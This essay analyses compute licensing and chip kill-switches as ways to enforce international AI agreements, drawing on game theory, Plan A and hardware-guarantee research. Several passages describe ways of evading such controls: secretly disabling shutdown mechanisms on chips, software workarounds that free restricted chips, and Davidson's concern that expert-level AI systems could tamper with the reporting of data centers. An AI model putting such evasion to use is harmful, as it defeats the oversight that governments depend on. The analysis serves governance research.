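A licensor could promise to pay the licensee if it withdraws a license without good cause, and could place the money with a third party in advance. This discourages false accusations, but only if somebody both sides trust can decide what counts as good cause.

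Paying compensation regardless of cause would avoid that problem but weaken deterrence. In the example, the licensee spent 10 and has a site worth 4 after revocation, so a payment of 6 would let it recover its costs. It would then lose only 5 from revocation, and q × r would have to reach 0.6 to deter the violation worth 3. A payment of 11 would remove the deterrent.

The United States once tried to enforce compensation for nationalized property by threatening to withdraw foreign aid. After Brazil nationalized a telephone company in 1962 and did not promptly agree on payment, Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to any government that took American-owned property and did not meet its obligations within six months. According to Thomas and Worrall, the United States invoked it only once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalized the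 fuel distribution facilities of American oil companies. Sri Lanka had already lost the aid and had nothing further to lose, so it responded by nationalizing virtually all the other petroleum marketing facilities.

The mechanism is general, although one case can't establish a rule. A licensor that withdraws all its chips at the first violation has none left to withdraw after the second. Partial revocation lets the licensor respond to later violations, which is a reason to prefer it even when total revocation would be credible.

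### Shared ownership

Companies often escape hold-up by merging, as GM and Fisher did. Sovereign states can't merge to protect a data center, so the nearest substitute is a joint venture. If firms from the licensor's country own half the example data center, any charge the licensor imposes on it falls partly on those firms. That reduces the licensor's temptation to hold up the licensee. But revocation then costs the licensee 5.5 instead of 11, so q × r must again be about 0.55 to deter the violation.

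Owning shares also does not guarantee control. GM bought 60 percent of Fisher Body in 1919, but the Fisher brothers seem to have kept complete control of the company for years afterwards. A foreign shareholder in a data center could be in the same position as GM if the host state controlled the staff and the site.

### Long-term relationships

If nobody can enforce a contract, the parties may still keep it because they want to go on dealing with each other. Thomas and Worrall model this with a foreign company and a host government that meet in round after round. The company decides how much to invest, and after production the government decides how much of the output to keep. Nothing stops the government from taking everything except the company's threat never to invest there again. The government therefore behaves well only if

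its agreed payment now + δ × the value of future dealings ≥ the whole output now,

where δ, as before, measures how much it values the next round.

Investment in this model starts low, because a large early investment would be too tempting to seize, and then grows. If the government doesn't mind waiting, the best contract also postpones payments to it, since a government that expects a large reward later has more reason to keep the deal in the meantime. As the rewards shift toward the government, the company's expected future profits shrink, which is Thomas and Worrall's version of the obsolescing bargain. If δ is high enough, investment eventually reaches the efficient level. Otherwise it stays below that level, and in some versions of the model no deal is possible below a minimum δ.

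With compute licenses, the licensee takes the company's place and the licensor takes the government's. Suppose the licensee starts one example data center per round and pays the licensor a fee of 2 for each, which leaves the licensee a gain of 3. A licensor that extracts 5.5 from the first data center loses the fee of 2 in every later round. It does better to keep to the agreed fee if 2 × δ / (1 − δ) is at least 5.5, which requires δ of about 0.73 or more. If five data centers are already running, the licensor can demand 27.5 at once, so it needs to be more patient, with δ of at least 0.93.

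The threat to end the relationship forever may also be hard to believe, because both parties might be better off making a new deal after a breach. A government that expects a new deal has less to fear from breaching. In one of Thomas and Worrall's simple cases, the efficient level of investment is possible when δ is at least 0.5, but δ must be at least about 0.71 if the parties can renegotiate after a breach. A licensor that expects customers to come back because they have nowhere else to buy chips is in the same position as the government.

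Long relationships therefore work best when the licensor has many years of chip sales ahead and the installed fleet is not too large compared with those future sales. They work badly when the licensor gives little weight to the future (a low δ), like a government that fears losing office.

### Investing in small steps

The last remedy is to put less at risk at a time. In *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, Pitchford and Snyder (2004) study an extreme case in which a buyer can enjoy everything a seller has built without paying, and no court can make it pay. If the seller has to build everything at once, it builds nothing, because it expects the buyer not to pay. They then let the seller build in installments, each followed by a payment, so a buyer that fails to pay loses all the remaining installments.

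For this to work, each installment must be no larger than the gain the buyer expects from the rest of the project. As the project nears completion, less remains to be gained, so the installments must shrink. In Pitchford and Snyder's numerical example, the ideal total investment is 1, and after each step there is a 10 percent chance that the relationship ends for unrelated reasons. The first installment is about 0.20, and their formula gives roughly 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04 for the next four. On average, the parties obtain 90 percent of the gains that a perfectly enforceable contract would give them.

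That figure depends partly on the assumption that the first units of investment are the most productive. The first installment alone secures 70 percent of the possible gains. The assumption could hold for chips that a company uses to serve customers, but a developer that wants to train a frontier model may gain little from the first fifth of the necessary cluster.

Pitchford and Snyder name several conditions under which the method fails. It fails if the parties know which installment is last, because the buyer will refuse to pay for that one, so the seller won't build it, and the same problem then arises with the installment before. A fixed cost for each inspection or restart has a similar effect, because near the end it exceeds the remaining gains. Some investments also can't be divided into installments. A data center needs its grid connection and much of its building before the first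 chip can run, and international inspections are expensive however few chips there are to inspect.

Operating licenses add a difficulty that is absent from the model, where a payment settles an installment for good. If chips need a new license every month, the licensor can hold up every chip installed so far at each renewal.

Suppose the licensee builds the example data center as ten modules, each costing 1, and pays the licensor a fee of 0.2 per module. After two modules, the licensor could extract 1.1 but would lose 1.6 in future fees, so it has no reason to extract. After three, it could extract 1.65 and would lose only 1.4. A licensee that foresees this stops at two modules, but then the licensor expects no more fees after the second and extracts the 1.1. That rules out the second module, and the same reasoning rules out the first.

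Under an export license, delivered chips keep running, so the licensor can hold up only the module that is waiting for its chips. Small steps then protect the licensee much better, but the licensor has less to threaten. An operating license could offer similar protection if each module's license became permanent after a period of good behavior. If only the latest three of the ten modules still needed renewal, the licensee would have 3.3 at stake instead of 11, and deterring the violation worth 3 would require q × r of about 0.91.

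## Theory: would the licensor really revoke?

Putting only the newest modules at risk protects the licensee from hold-up, but it deters violations only if the licensor nearly always revokes when one is detected. The licensor may be reluctant to do so, because revoking costs it sales and invites retaliation, and the violation has already happened by the time it has to decide.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) pointed out that a party that threatens mutual harm has no incentive to carry out the threat, before or after the event. It only wants the other side to believe the threat. Schelling's remedy is to give up the freedom to back down. For example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000 can bet a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth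 to him, so the seller can see that he won't pay it.

The bet's weakness is that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. Bets with many people would be harder to undo, because the seller would have to negotiate with all of them. A licensor needs a similar commitment, one that nobody can quietly cancel and that leaves the licensor worse off renewing a license after a violation than revoking it.

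A public declaration is unlikely to be enough. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that it would be hard to keep the Soviet Union from expecting the United States to reconsider and offer what his children called "one more chance".

### The chain-store paradox

Game theory's standard example of this problem is a game that Trockel (1986) traces to Reinhard Selten's 1978 work. A company has a store in each of 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The company earns 5 in a town if the rival stays out, 2 if it shares the market and 0 if it starts a price war. The rival earns 1 if it stays out, 2 if the company shares the market and 0 in a price war.

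The company would like to fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. But in the twentieth town there is nobody left to frighten, so it shares the market and takes the 2. The last rival can work this out, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not deter it, and the company shares that market too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 rivals open shops, and the company earns 40 in total instead of 100. Selten called this a paradox because the logic is valid but sensible people would not expect the company to behave that way.

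A five-year license with quarterly renewals also has 20 rounds and a known end. An open-ended agreement avoids the problem, since it has no last round to reason back from.

Doubt about the licensor's motives also makes its threat to revoke more credible. Later work by Kreps and Wilson, which Trockel cites, allows for a small chance that the company enjoys price wars. Suppose a rival gains as much from sharing the market as it would lose in a fight. In the last town, it stays out only if it thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that the company likes fighting. With ten towns left, a chance of about 0.1 percent is enough to keep it out, because even a company that dislikes fighting then has a reason to pretend it likes it. A licensor with a few officials known for rigidity might benefit in the same way, although the effect would fade as the agreement neared its end.

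### When reputation is enough

For an open-ended agreement, the test is whether the licensor's reputation is worth more than the cost of revoking. Let C be that cost, which the licensor pays once. Let B be what it loses in each later period if it forgives the violation, because other licensees see this and take more liberties. Valued today, those losses add up to δB + δ²B + δ³B and so on, which equals δB / (1 − δ). The licensor therefore revokes when

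**C ≤ δB / (1 − δ)**, or equivalently δ ≥ C / (B + C).

With C = 6 and B = 1, the licensor revokes after a violation only if δ is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. At δ = 0.9, it would lose 9 by forgiving the violation, which is more than C, so it revokes. At δ = 0.8, it would lose only 4, so it renews.

B is hard to estimate. It depends partly on whether the licensor has a reputation to lose, and *successful* threats do little to create one. As the forum post *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* explains, keeping a promise gives others a reason to trust the next one, but nobody carries out a threat that works. A licensor that has deterred four violations has provided no new evidence about how it would respond to one that actually occurred.

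### What revoking costs the licensor

C includes the profits that chipmakers and cloud companies lose when a customer is cut off. A few firms bear this loss, while the benefit of a safer world is spread thinly over everyone, so the firms have more reason to lobby than the public does. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of market concentration in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that dominant firms have both the money and the motive to seek political influence. If lost profit accounts for 2 of the 6 in C and lobbying leads officials to count it twice, C rises to 8 and the required δ rises to 0.89. The pressure is weaker when chips are scarce, because a seller can redirect the canceled order to the next customer and loses less.

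The licensor may also rely on the licensee. Akimitsu measures concentration on an index where 10,000 means a single producer, and for minerals treats each country as one producer. Gallium production, which China dominates, scores close to 9,800, equivalent to a share of about 99 percent. Rare-earth processing scores 8,100. These minerals make up so little of a finished product's cost that a higher price hardly matters, so the danger is losing the supply altogether.

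A licensor deciding whether to revoke China's access to chips has to include the risk of an embargo in C. If revocation costs 2 directly and has a 40 percent chance of provoking an embargo that costs another 10, C is 6. Refineries outside China that cut the damage from an embargo to 5 would reduce C to 4 and the required δ to 0.8. Building them before any violation would make the threat to revoke more believable without any statement about chips.

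Elections can lower δ because a new government may have different aims. Standard models miss this because they assume that a state's preferences stay fixed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls the problem "type shift". The paper studies a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but the problem applies here too. Suppose a government discounts the future at δ = 0.95 a year, but each year there is a 20 percent chance that a successor will stop caring about the license policy. A reputation for enforcing the policy is worth keeping only while the policy survives, so the effective δ is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. At that value the licensor fails the test above, and it would pass only if the yearly chance of abandonment were below about 10 percent.

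Patell and Guest think a stake the state would forfeit could work better than reputation. They use the stake to back a promise of restraint, but it could also back a threat to revoke. The licensor could deposit 5 with a third party and lose it if it renewed a license after an independent panel found a violation. Revoking would then leave the licensor only 1 worse off than renewing, and δ would need to be only 0.5. However, the third party could come under pressure to return the money, like the person who took the house buyer's bet. Patell and Guest also note that such arrangements are largely unprecedented and that what is at stake in advanced AI could far exceed any plausible deposit.

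### After the violation, both sides want a deal

Even a licensor that revokes may not hold out for long. Suppose the license is worth 2 a quarter to the licensor and 5 to the licensee, and revocation reduces both to zero. Once the licensee has violated, the threat has failed and both would gain by restoring access. Schelling noticed this shared interest in undoing the commitment, and Farrell and Maskin (1989) built it into the theory of repeated games in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. They found that in many games the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits how much cooperation threats can sustain. A licensee that expects to regain access within a quarter fears losing only one quarter's access, even if the revocation is described as permanent.

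The problem is smaller if the licensee's access is dangerous to the licensor. If each quarter of continued access does the licensor 3 units of harm, the license is worth −1 to the licensor, which then has no reason to restore access. The licensor is therefore most tempted to renegotiate after violations that look minor or finished, such as a skipped test or a training run that has already ended.

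Theorists have also looked for punishments that survive renegotiation. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) gives a general result on sustaining cooperation when punishments are not allowed to harm both players. The punisher must do at least as well during the punishment as it would by forgiving, so it has no reason to stop early.

With compute, the violator could keep its license on worse terms. For four quarters, it would pay an extra 4 in advance each quarter, leaving the licensor with 6 and itself with 1. The licensor prefers 6 to the usual 2, and the violator prefers a bad year followed by normal terms to losing access for good. At δ = 0.9 per quarter, the violator loses about 12.4 from this penalty. It would lose 45 from permanent revocation, but if it thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the licensor would stick to that, the expected loss is 9. The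 smaller penalty therefore deters more, provided the violator is nearly sure it will have to pay.

Because the extra payments transfer value instead of destroying it, no other deal would make both sides better off. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that a similar arrangement is almost always possible between two sufficiently patient players. But their standard is weak, since it requires only that the players never reach a point in their plan where both would prefer to jump to another point in the same plan.

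Treaty designers have reasons to use this theory cautiously. A licensor that earns 6 instead of 2 after a violation has a motive to invent violations, so the penalty that solves the renegotiation problem brings back hold-up. Paying the money to a third party removes that motive, but it also removes the licensor's reason to insist on payment. *Renegotiation Proofness and Climate Agreements* also describes two counterintuitive predictions of the theory, one of which is that countries cooperate more when each contribution costs them more.

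### Small cuts

Schelling preferred a series of small threats to one large one. If a donor threatens to end all foreign aid over a misuse of funds, the recipient may not believe it, because ending aid would hurt both sides badly. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is more believable, provided no cut is large enough to leave the recipient helpless or cause a diplomatic breach. If the recipient doubts the threat, the first few cuts will show that the donor is serious without doing much harm.

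In the repeated-game test, a smaller cut lowers the δ the licensor needs only if the cost C shrinks proportionally more than the benefit B. If the licensor withdraws a tenth of the compute and both fall to a tenth, C is 0.6, B is 0.1, and the required δ is still 6/7. C plausibly falls faster than B when the main cost is retaliation, since a rival might ignore a 10 percent cut but respond fiercely to a total one. If C is proportional to the square of the cut, a 10 percent cut reduces it to 0.06, and the required δ falls to about 0.38.

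The licensee also has to be able to tell that it is being punished. In 1950, the agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. It had not set the base amounts, so nobody could have checked whether it had raised or cut a country's aid, and Schelling reports that the announcement was not believed. A cut to an operating license is easier to check, because each license states an allowance in operations. A treaty could publish the normal allowance and the reduction for each type of violation.

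Small cuts to the compute allowance suit violations that happen in stages. A long training run can pass several limits, each with its own penalty, whereas a stolen model is gone at once. If the only punishment is full revocation, a licensee can also proceed in steps too small to provoke a response. Schelling therefore recommends attaching penalties to visible preparations for a violation, even harmless ones. The licensor could cut the allowance when an operator disables a meter or turns away an inspector, without having to prove what the operator was hiding.

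### Does automatic expiry help?

When a license expires, a single licensor still decides whether to renew it, and one that prefers to renew can sign the next license. Expiry therefore lacks the feature that makes a time lock on a bank vault protect the staff from threats, which is that they can't open it.

Expiry matters when several parties have to sign. Suppose three states share the power to license, and each would independently choose to punish a detected violation with probability 0.4. If revocation requires all three to agree, it happens with probability 0.4³, or 6.4 percent. If the license instead lapses unless all three sign, the licensee keeps access only when none of them refuses. The probability of that is 0.6³, or 21.6 percent, so the licensee loses access 78.4 percent of the time. Each state is as willing to punish as before, but r is about 12 times as high. Iran's 2015 nuclear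 deal had a similar rule, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

Having more signers also makes the commitment harder to undo, as with the house buyer who bets with many people. If renewal needs unanimity, a violator has to win over all three states to keep its license, rather than only one, as it would if revocation needed unanimity.

The 78.4 percent figure assumes that the three licensors decide independently, but allies that fear the same retaliation will tend to decide together. If they do so half the time, the chance of a cut-off falls to 59 percent, and if they always do, it falls to 40 percent, the same as with a single licensor.

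### Wrongful cut-offs

A license that lapses unless renewed can lapse by mistake. An inspector may misread a log, a signature may arrive late, or an official may believe a false report. If each quarterly renewal has a 1 percent chance of such an error, the chance of at least one wrongful cut-off in five years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If any of three states can block renewal and each makes errors at that rate, the chance rises to about 45 percent.

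| Who decides | Cut-off after a detected violation | At least one wrongful cut-off in five years |
|---|---|---|
| One licensor | 40% | 18% |
| Three, and all must agree to revoke | 6.4% | 0.002% |
| Three, and two must agree to revoke | 35% | 0.6% |
| Three, and any one can refuse renewal | 78% | 45% |

Requiring two of the three to refuse looks like a good compromise if the states err independently. It then punishes violations almost as often as a single licensor would, with about a thirtieth of the risk of a mistake. But if all three rely on the same faulty meter, they will make the same mistake, and the risk returns to 18 percent.

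Short licenses raise the risk of a wrongful cut-off because they must be renewed more often. Keeping that risk to 5 percent over five years of daily renewals would require an error rate of about 1 in 36,000 renewals. A two-week grace period would leave time to correct a late signature or a misread log, but it would also give a violator two more weeks of computing.

### The promise not to revoke

A threat offers the licensee a choice only if complying will spare it the punishment. Schelling gives the example of a guard who says, "One more step and I shoot." The warning works only because it implies that the guard won't shoot someone who stops.

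Let w be the chance that the licensee loses its license even if it complies, through error or bad faith. The deterrence condition becomes

**q × r × (1 − w) × (V − A) ≥ G**

When w is 1, the left side is zero and the threat has no force, however certain and painful revocation would be. This may help explain why powerful states are often bad at coercion. *The Art of Coercion*, a study of threats against nuclear weapons programs, cites estimates that US threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time. It argues that many failed because the target expected to suffer whatever it did.

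One cause is that the coercer wants several things at once. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa faced pressure over both its nuclear program and apartheid. Its leaders concluded that nuclear concessions would bring no relief from sanctions, because the pressure over apartheid would continue. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. A compute license would have the same problem if the licensor also restricted chips for military or trade reasons. China would have little reason to accept a training limit if it expected to lose the chips anyway in the next trade dispute.

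Renewals are a natural occasion for new demands. *The Art of Coercion* gives the example of Hawaii, whose sugar growers came to depend on American buyers under an 1876 trade deal. When the deal came up for renewal, the United States used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor, even though Hawaii had not broken any promise.

Measures that strengthen the threat of revocation can weaken the assurance that a compliant licensee will keep its license, a trade-off that *The Art of Coercion* calls the assurance dilemma. Letting any of three states refuse renewal raises r, but it also lets each of them punish a licensee that has complied. If each state has a 5 percent chance per year of refusing for reasons unrelated to compliance, the licensee has a 54 percent chance of losing the license within five years even if it complies. An expected loss of 24 from cheating would then fall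 to about 11.

Public opinion may not correct this imbalance. Leaders can commit themselves to a threat by making it so publicly that backing down would look weak. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

A record of restraint does seem to help. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), asked 1,028 Americans to advise on an imaginary crisis in which China demanded US recognition of its claim to islands that Japan administers. Some participants read that China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam, and others that it had broken the bargain by making further demands. The first group was about 13 percent less willing to resist. Telling participants that China was militarily superior made its threat more believable and its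 assurance less so, but the effect on the assurance was only about half as large. Greater power therefore still helped China on balance, which suggests that the harm to assurances need not cancel the benefit of a stronger threat. The participants were ordinary citizens reading a story, and officials who could lose a data center may judge assurances more carefully.

A treaty could also write the assurance into the renewal procedure. The safety license could be separate from other trade restrictions, with a promise that disputes over tariffs or territory would not affect it. *The Art of Coercion* calls this disentangling demands. The license could then renew automatically whenever inspectors certified compliance, unless two of the three states objected within a fixed time. Without a certificate, it would lapse unless all three signed. No single state could then cut off a compliant licensee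 out of hostility or protect a violator out of timidity. Pressure would shift to the inspectors, because their certificate would largely decide whether the license was renewed.

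## Theory: rivals who license each other's chips

In the cases so far, nobody could switch off the licensor's own chips. Under mutual licensing, two rivals can each switch off the other's. This limits hold-up, because a state that uses its switch to demand a trade concession risks having its own data centers shut off in return. For the same reason, it may hesitate to punish a real violation.

The AI Futures Project published the best-known version, Plan A, in July 2026. It describes year by year what the project thinks the United States and China should do, and isn't meant as a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, outlines the steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. They move all these chips into licensed data centers that the other side's auditors can inspect.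 The planners expect to find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead.

AI then improves up to a limit that both countries raise together. They pause its progress in the mid-2030s, when it is about as capable as the best human experts, and build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, around 2040. The planners want to finish within a decade or two because they expect the deal to collapse eventually, as other arms control agreements have. A planned end also brings back the last-round problem, since the threat to withdraw chips weakens as 2040 approaches.

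### Two switches

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, told 80,000 Hours that American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Governments might suspect that someone could hack this mechanism, so Plan A adds a cruder one. The United States would build its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada, so that each could seize the other's. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips rather than let the rival capture them. An attempted seizure would therefore have the same result as a missile strike on data centers in Virginia, with less risk of a world war.

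The switches cover only data centers built after the deal, so using them would return both countries to roughly where they started.

Kokotajlo wants the licensor to lose a lot by using the switch, so that nobody uses it in a tariff dispute. That loss also makes the reputation test harder to pass. A licensor that lost 6 by revoking needed δ of at least 0.86. If it also expects to lose data centers worth 60, its total loss is 66 and δ must be at least 0.985. At δ = 0.9, it would revoke only if forgiving the violation meant losing more than 7 in every later period, which is true of some violations but not of many others.

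If one country shuts off its rival's chips, the rival will probably retaliate by shutting off that country's chips. It has little left to lose by doing so, and retaliating makes the race that follows more even.

### When cooperation beats racing

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their series on hardware guarantees, modeled whether two rivals would keep an AI agreement. Each can cooperate or secretly violate. Once one side detects a violation, both race. The model has four terms:

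- **U(C)** is the value of continued cooperation, which they set to 1.
- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race and avoiding catastrophe, so U(W) = 2 means that a country values winning twice as much as cooperating.
- **P(doom)** is the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a major war or loss of control over AI.
- **P(W|D)** is the chance that the side that violates first wins the race, provided there is no catastrophe.

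Losing is worth 0, the same as catastrophe. Cooperation is therefore stable when

**U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1**

With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, a violation is worthwhile for a country only if its chance of winning, P(W|D), exceeds 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. That is odds of nearly three to one. Aarne and Petrie think monitoring could detect violations fast enough to make such odds unlikely.

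They chose 10 percent for P(doom) partly because of a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers. The median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and they reasoned that an uncoordinated race should be riskier than that. U(W) is closer to guesswork. A state that cares mainly about keeping what it has would put it near 1, while a state that values each extra share of the world's resources equally could put it anywhere from 2 to 10. The result depends heavily on U(W). Setting it to 2 lowers the limit on P(W|D) from 0.74 to 0.56, though also raising P(doom) to a third brings the limit back to 0.75.

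If P(doom) is high enough, no head start makes racing worthwhile. Under the inequality, the threshold is 1 − 1/U(W), or a third when U(W) is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie give it as 1/U(W), which doesn't follow from their own condition.) They call it unrealistic that no head start would be enough, because a country far enough ahead could slow down and make its own progress safer.

The paper also acknowledges that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing to a rival is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit on P(W|D) drops from 0.74 to 0.61. Another simplification is that any violation ends the agreement, although real violations range from refusing an inspection to secretly training a forbidden model.

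The same test applies to a country deciding whether to join. If U(W) were 1.5 and P(doom) were 0.2, a country with an 80 percent chance of winning would still gain by signing, because racing would be worth 0.96 to it and cooperating would be worth 1. If the leading country preferred to race, the country behind could offer it concessions that raised the value of cooperating above 1.

In this model the only punishment is a race, which the injured side wants anyway once its rival has started. A license could help by shrinking the violator's head start. Suppose the first violator wins 85 percent of the time if its chips keep running, and 50 percent if the other side revokes promptly. The violator's average chance of winning falls below 74 percent when q × r exceeds about 0.31. This requirement is modest if the injured side is willing to revoke at all.

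### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, each chip provides other countries with proof of what it has computed but doesn't block anything. In a ruleset-based agreement, chips block forbidden computations, and no country can change the rules alone.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable than blocking, although blocking looks safer. When chips only report, a country that detects a violation can immediately drop the restrictions on its own research, so P(W|D) stays close to 0.5. When chips enforce the rules, a country that has secretly found a workaround can race while its rival's chips are still restricted. A workaround that exploits a software flaw could free a very large number of chips at once.

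Verification is risky because both sides keep huge amounts of unrestricted compute, and if the agreement fails they can turn all of it to forbidden research the same day. Aarne and Petrie agree that binding rules would be better if a few hours of violation could be decisive, but in April 2025 they did not find that plausible. That possibility is harder to dismiss under Plan A. Forethought calculates that by 2040 the extra compute could shorten a year-long burst of AI-driven research to as little as a day.

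An operating license can also support a verification-based agreement in a narrower way. A government might claim to have lost chips that it had actually moved to a secret site. If the other side could refuse licenses for those particular chips, the government would gain nothing by hiding them, and the refusal would do no further harm to a government that had truly lost its chips.

### Who signs the next update

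Under Plan A, each country's chips depend on one rival. Aarne and Petrie instead analyze a shared system, in which every chip follows the same rules and a small group of major states, the approvers, must all sign any change. Each update expires after about three months, or perhaps one month while engineers are still finding bugs.

Expiry keeps everyone on the latest rules, but it also lets any approver threaten to stop all the chips by refusing to sign. Its own chips would stop too, which discourages the threat. But if it has secretly disabled the mechanism on those chips, refusing to sign would stop only the other countries' chips.

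Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest requiring every approver's signature for new rules, but fewer signatures to keep the current rules in force for another term. That would make it harder for one approver to extract concessions by refusing to sign, but it allows a different kind of cheating. Suppose three approvers agree on stricter rules after a safety scare. If one signature is enough for an extension, any of them could secretly extend the old rules for some of its own data centers, and the chips there could not detect that a newer update existed.

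| Signatures needed to extend the current rules | Who can make all chips lapse | Who can secretly keep the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | All three together | Any one state |
| Two of three | Any two states | Any two states |
| All three | Any one state | All three together |

Requiring two signatures is a compromise, but with only three approvers, two could act together against the third. Chips could also report which rules they are running, but a country could say that chips that failed to report were lost in transit. A more technical remedy is to store each approver's signing key in a secure processor that numbers every signature and refuses to sign conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

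Voting by many states would not avoid the problem. If a rule needed 7 of 10 votes, a major state would insist on having 4, enough to block it. With fewer, it could not stop the others from, for example, slowing down a type of chip that only it used. Smaller states might share one approver's seat. But every additional veto makes it harder to tighten the rules, because the least worried approver can block the change.

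If expired chips fell back on the baseline ruleset instead of locking completely, a hostage-taker could demand less. For example, if a country would lose 60 units of value in a complete lockdown but only 20 under the fallback, a hostage-taker could extract at most 20. Separate extensions might then be unnecessary, and states might accept majority voting, because a country that lost a vote could tolerate the fallback temporarily. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept losing frontier research indefinitely, and they expect the fallback to be very hard to build into early versions.

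The fallback weakens punishment by the same amount, since revocation could also take away only 20. One answer is to accept the veto where it matters most, by letting any approver stop the chips used for AI research. Chips that serve hospitals and businesses would always keep their fallback.

### Would the victim press the switch?

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, doubts that a country would use its shutdown switch in time, or at all. Detection might take several days, and the burst of research could be over by then. The violator could copy its new models and algorithms to another site before losing its data centers. It could also secretly disable the switch or send troops to defend the buildings. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centers.

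Davidson's main worry is that a country would choose not to shut down the other's chips after a violation. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking, but with chips the same fear would keep a country from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the deal, China could either keep its data centers and race, or shut down American data centers and lose its own in return. The second choice might also leave China further behind, because the American reserve of older compute is much larger.

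The economic cost of a full shutdown keeps growing. Destroying data centers alone would not be enough, because surviving chip factories could replace them and surviving robots could rebuild the factories. Davidson argues that by the late 2030s, a full shutdown would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson compares this with Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls, where far less money was at stake.

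Aarne and Petrie's terms help show when the objection holds. A country that joins the race second has an expected payoff of U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × (1 − P(W|D)). With the values above, that is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.26, or about 0.35. If a shutdown in which both sides lose their new data centers is worth 0.25 to the country, it will race. It will prefer the shutdown only if it thinks a race carries more than about a 36 percent chance of catastrophe.

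If the violator's head start is large enough to give it a 90 percent chance of winning, racing is worth only about 0.14 to the victim, so the victim would rather shut everything down even with P(doom) at 10 percent. The threat is therefore most believable against the most serious violations, provided the shutdown still works. If the violator has already copied its best models elsewhere, the shutdown might be worth only 0.1 to the victim, which would then prefer to race.

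Kokotajlo accepted much of this in the 80,000 Hours interview and gave an example in which a new American president who favors AI sees real progress on safety and lets companies build superintelligence. Other governments are uneasy but not frightened enough to wreck their economies, so the United States calls their bluff. Kokotajlo argues that these governments would hold back only if they thought the danger was fairly low, and that the world would still have gained several years of slower, more open research.

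The 36 percent figure shows a weakness in that defense, because a government could believe that a race had a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and still leave the data centers standing. Kokotajlo himself worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous, and the switch does not protect against a danger that officials on both sides have misjudged.

Kokotajlo has a stronger answer on detection. Plan A requires companies to publish in real time what happens in their research data centers, so rival companies and foreign governments could spot a violation much faster than an inspector who visits monthly. This helps less if the violator has tampered with the reporting, and Davidson fears that millions of expert-level AI systems could search for ways to do that.

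To prevent hesitation, Davidson proposes letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centers when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat believable by removing the freedom to back down, as Schelling recommended. But a false alarm could then destroy much of both economies before anybody had checked it.

The codes could partly fill the gap between protest and destruction that the LessWrong critique *AI 2040* complains of. A country could withhold them from a tenth of its rival's chips for a week and, unlike a bombed data center, the chips would work again afterwards. Such a small cut would not stop a secret attempt to build superintelligence.

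A third power creates a further problem. If Europe caught up, it would presumably put some data centers within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then have to trust China to punish a European violation. But Davidson points out that China and Europe could violate the agreement together, and the United States could not stop them.

### Building fewer chips

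Davidson would rather avoid the problem by banning new data centers and chip factories while letting algorithms improve slowly. If that deal failed, the countries would have no extra compute to race with, and building it would take time. They could also switch to Plan A later, whereas dismantling data centers would be much harder.

Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative, but gave two reasons for preferring Plan A. The first is that algorithmic progress can't be reversed. The second is that extra compute makes safer methods more practical. If a safer method needs ten times as many chips, a country whose supply is growing quickly can still use it, but a country with a fixed supply would have to slow down tenfold. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, a commenter who had worked on the scenario favored a similar variant that heavily restricts the supply of chips,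 and guessed that in many cases this alone would add 15 to 30 years.

The choice matters for a licensing system because the threat of revoking a license on new chips grows with the licensed fleet, but so does the damage the fleet could do before anyone revoked the license.

### The agreement clock

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, quantified how growing compute erodes a pause. In the model, a follower starts six months behind a leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because 81 percent of its progress initially comes from the leader's ideas, and it has fewer of them left to draw on as the gap closes.

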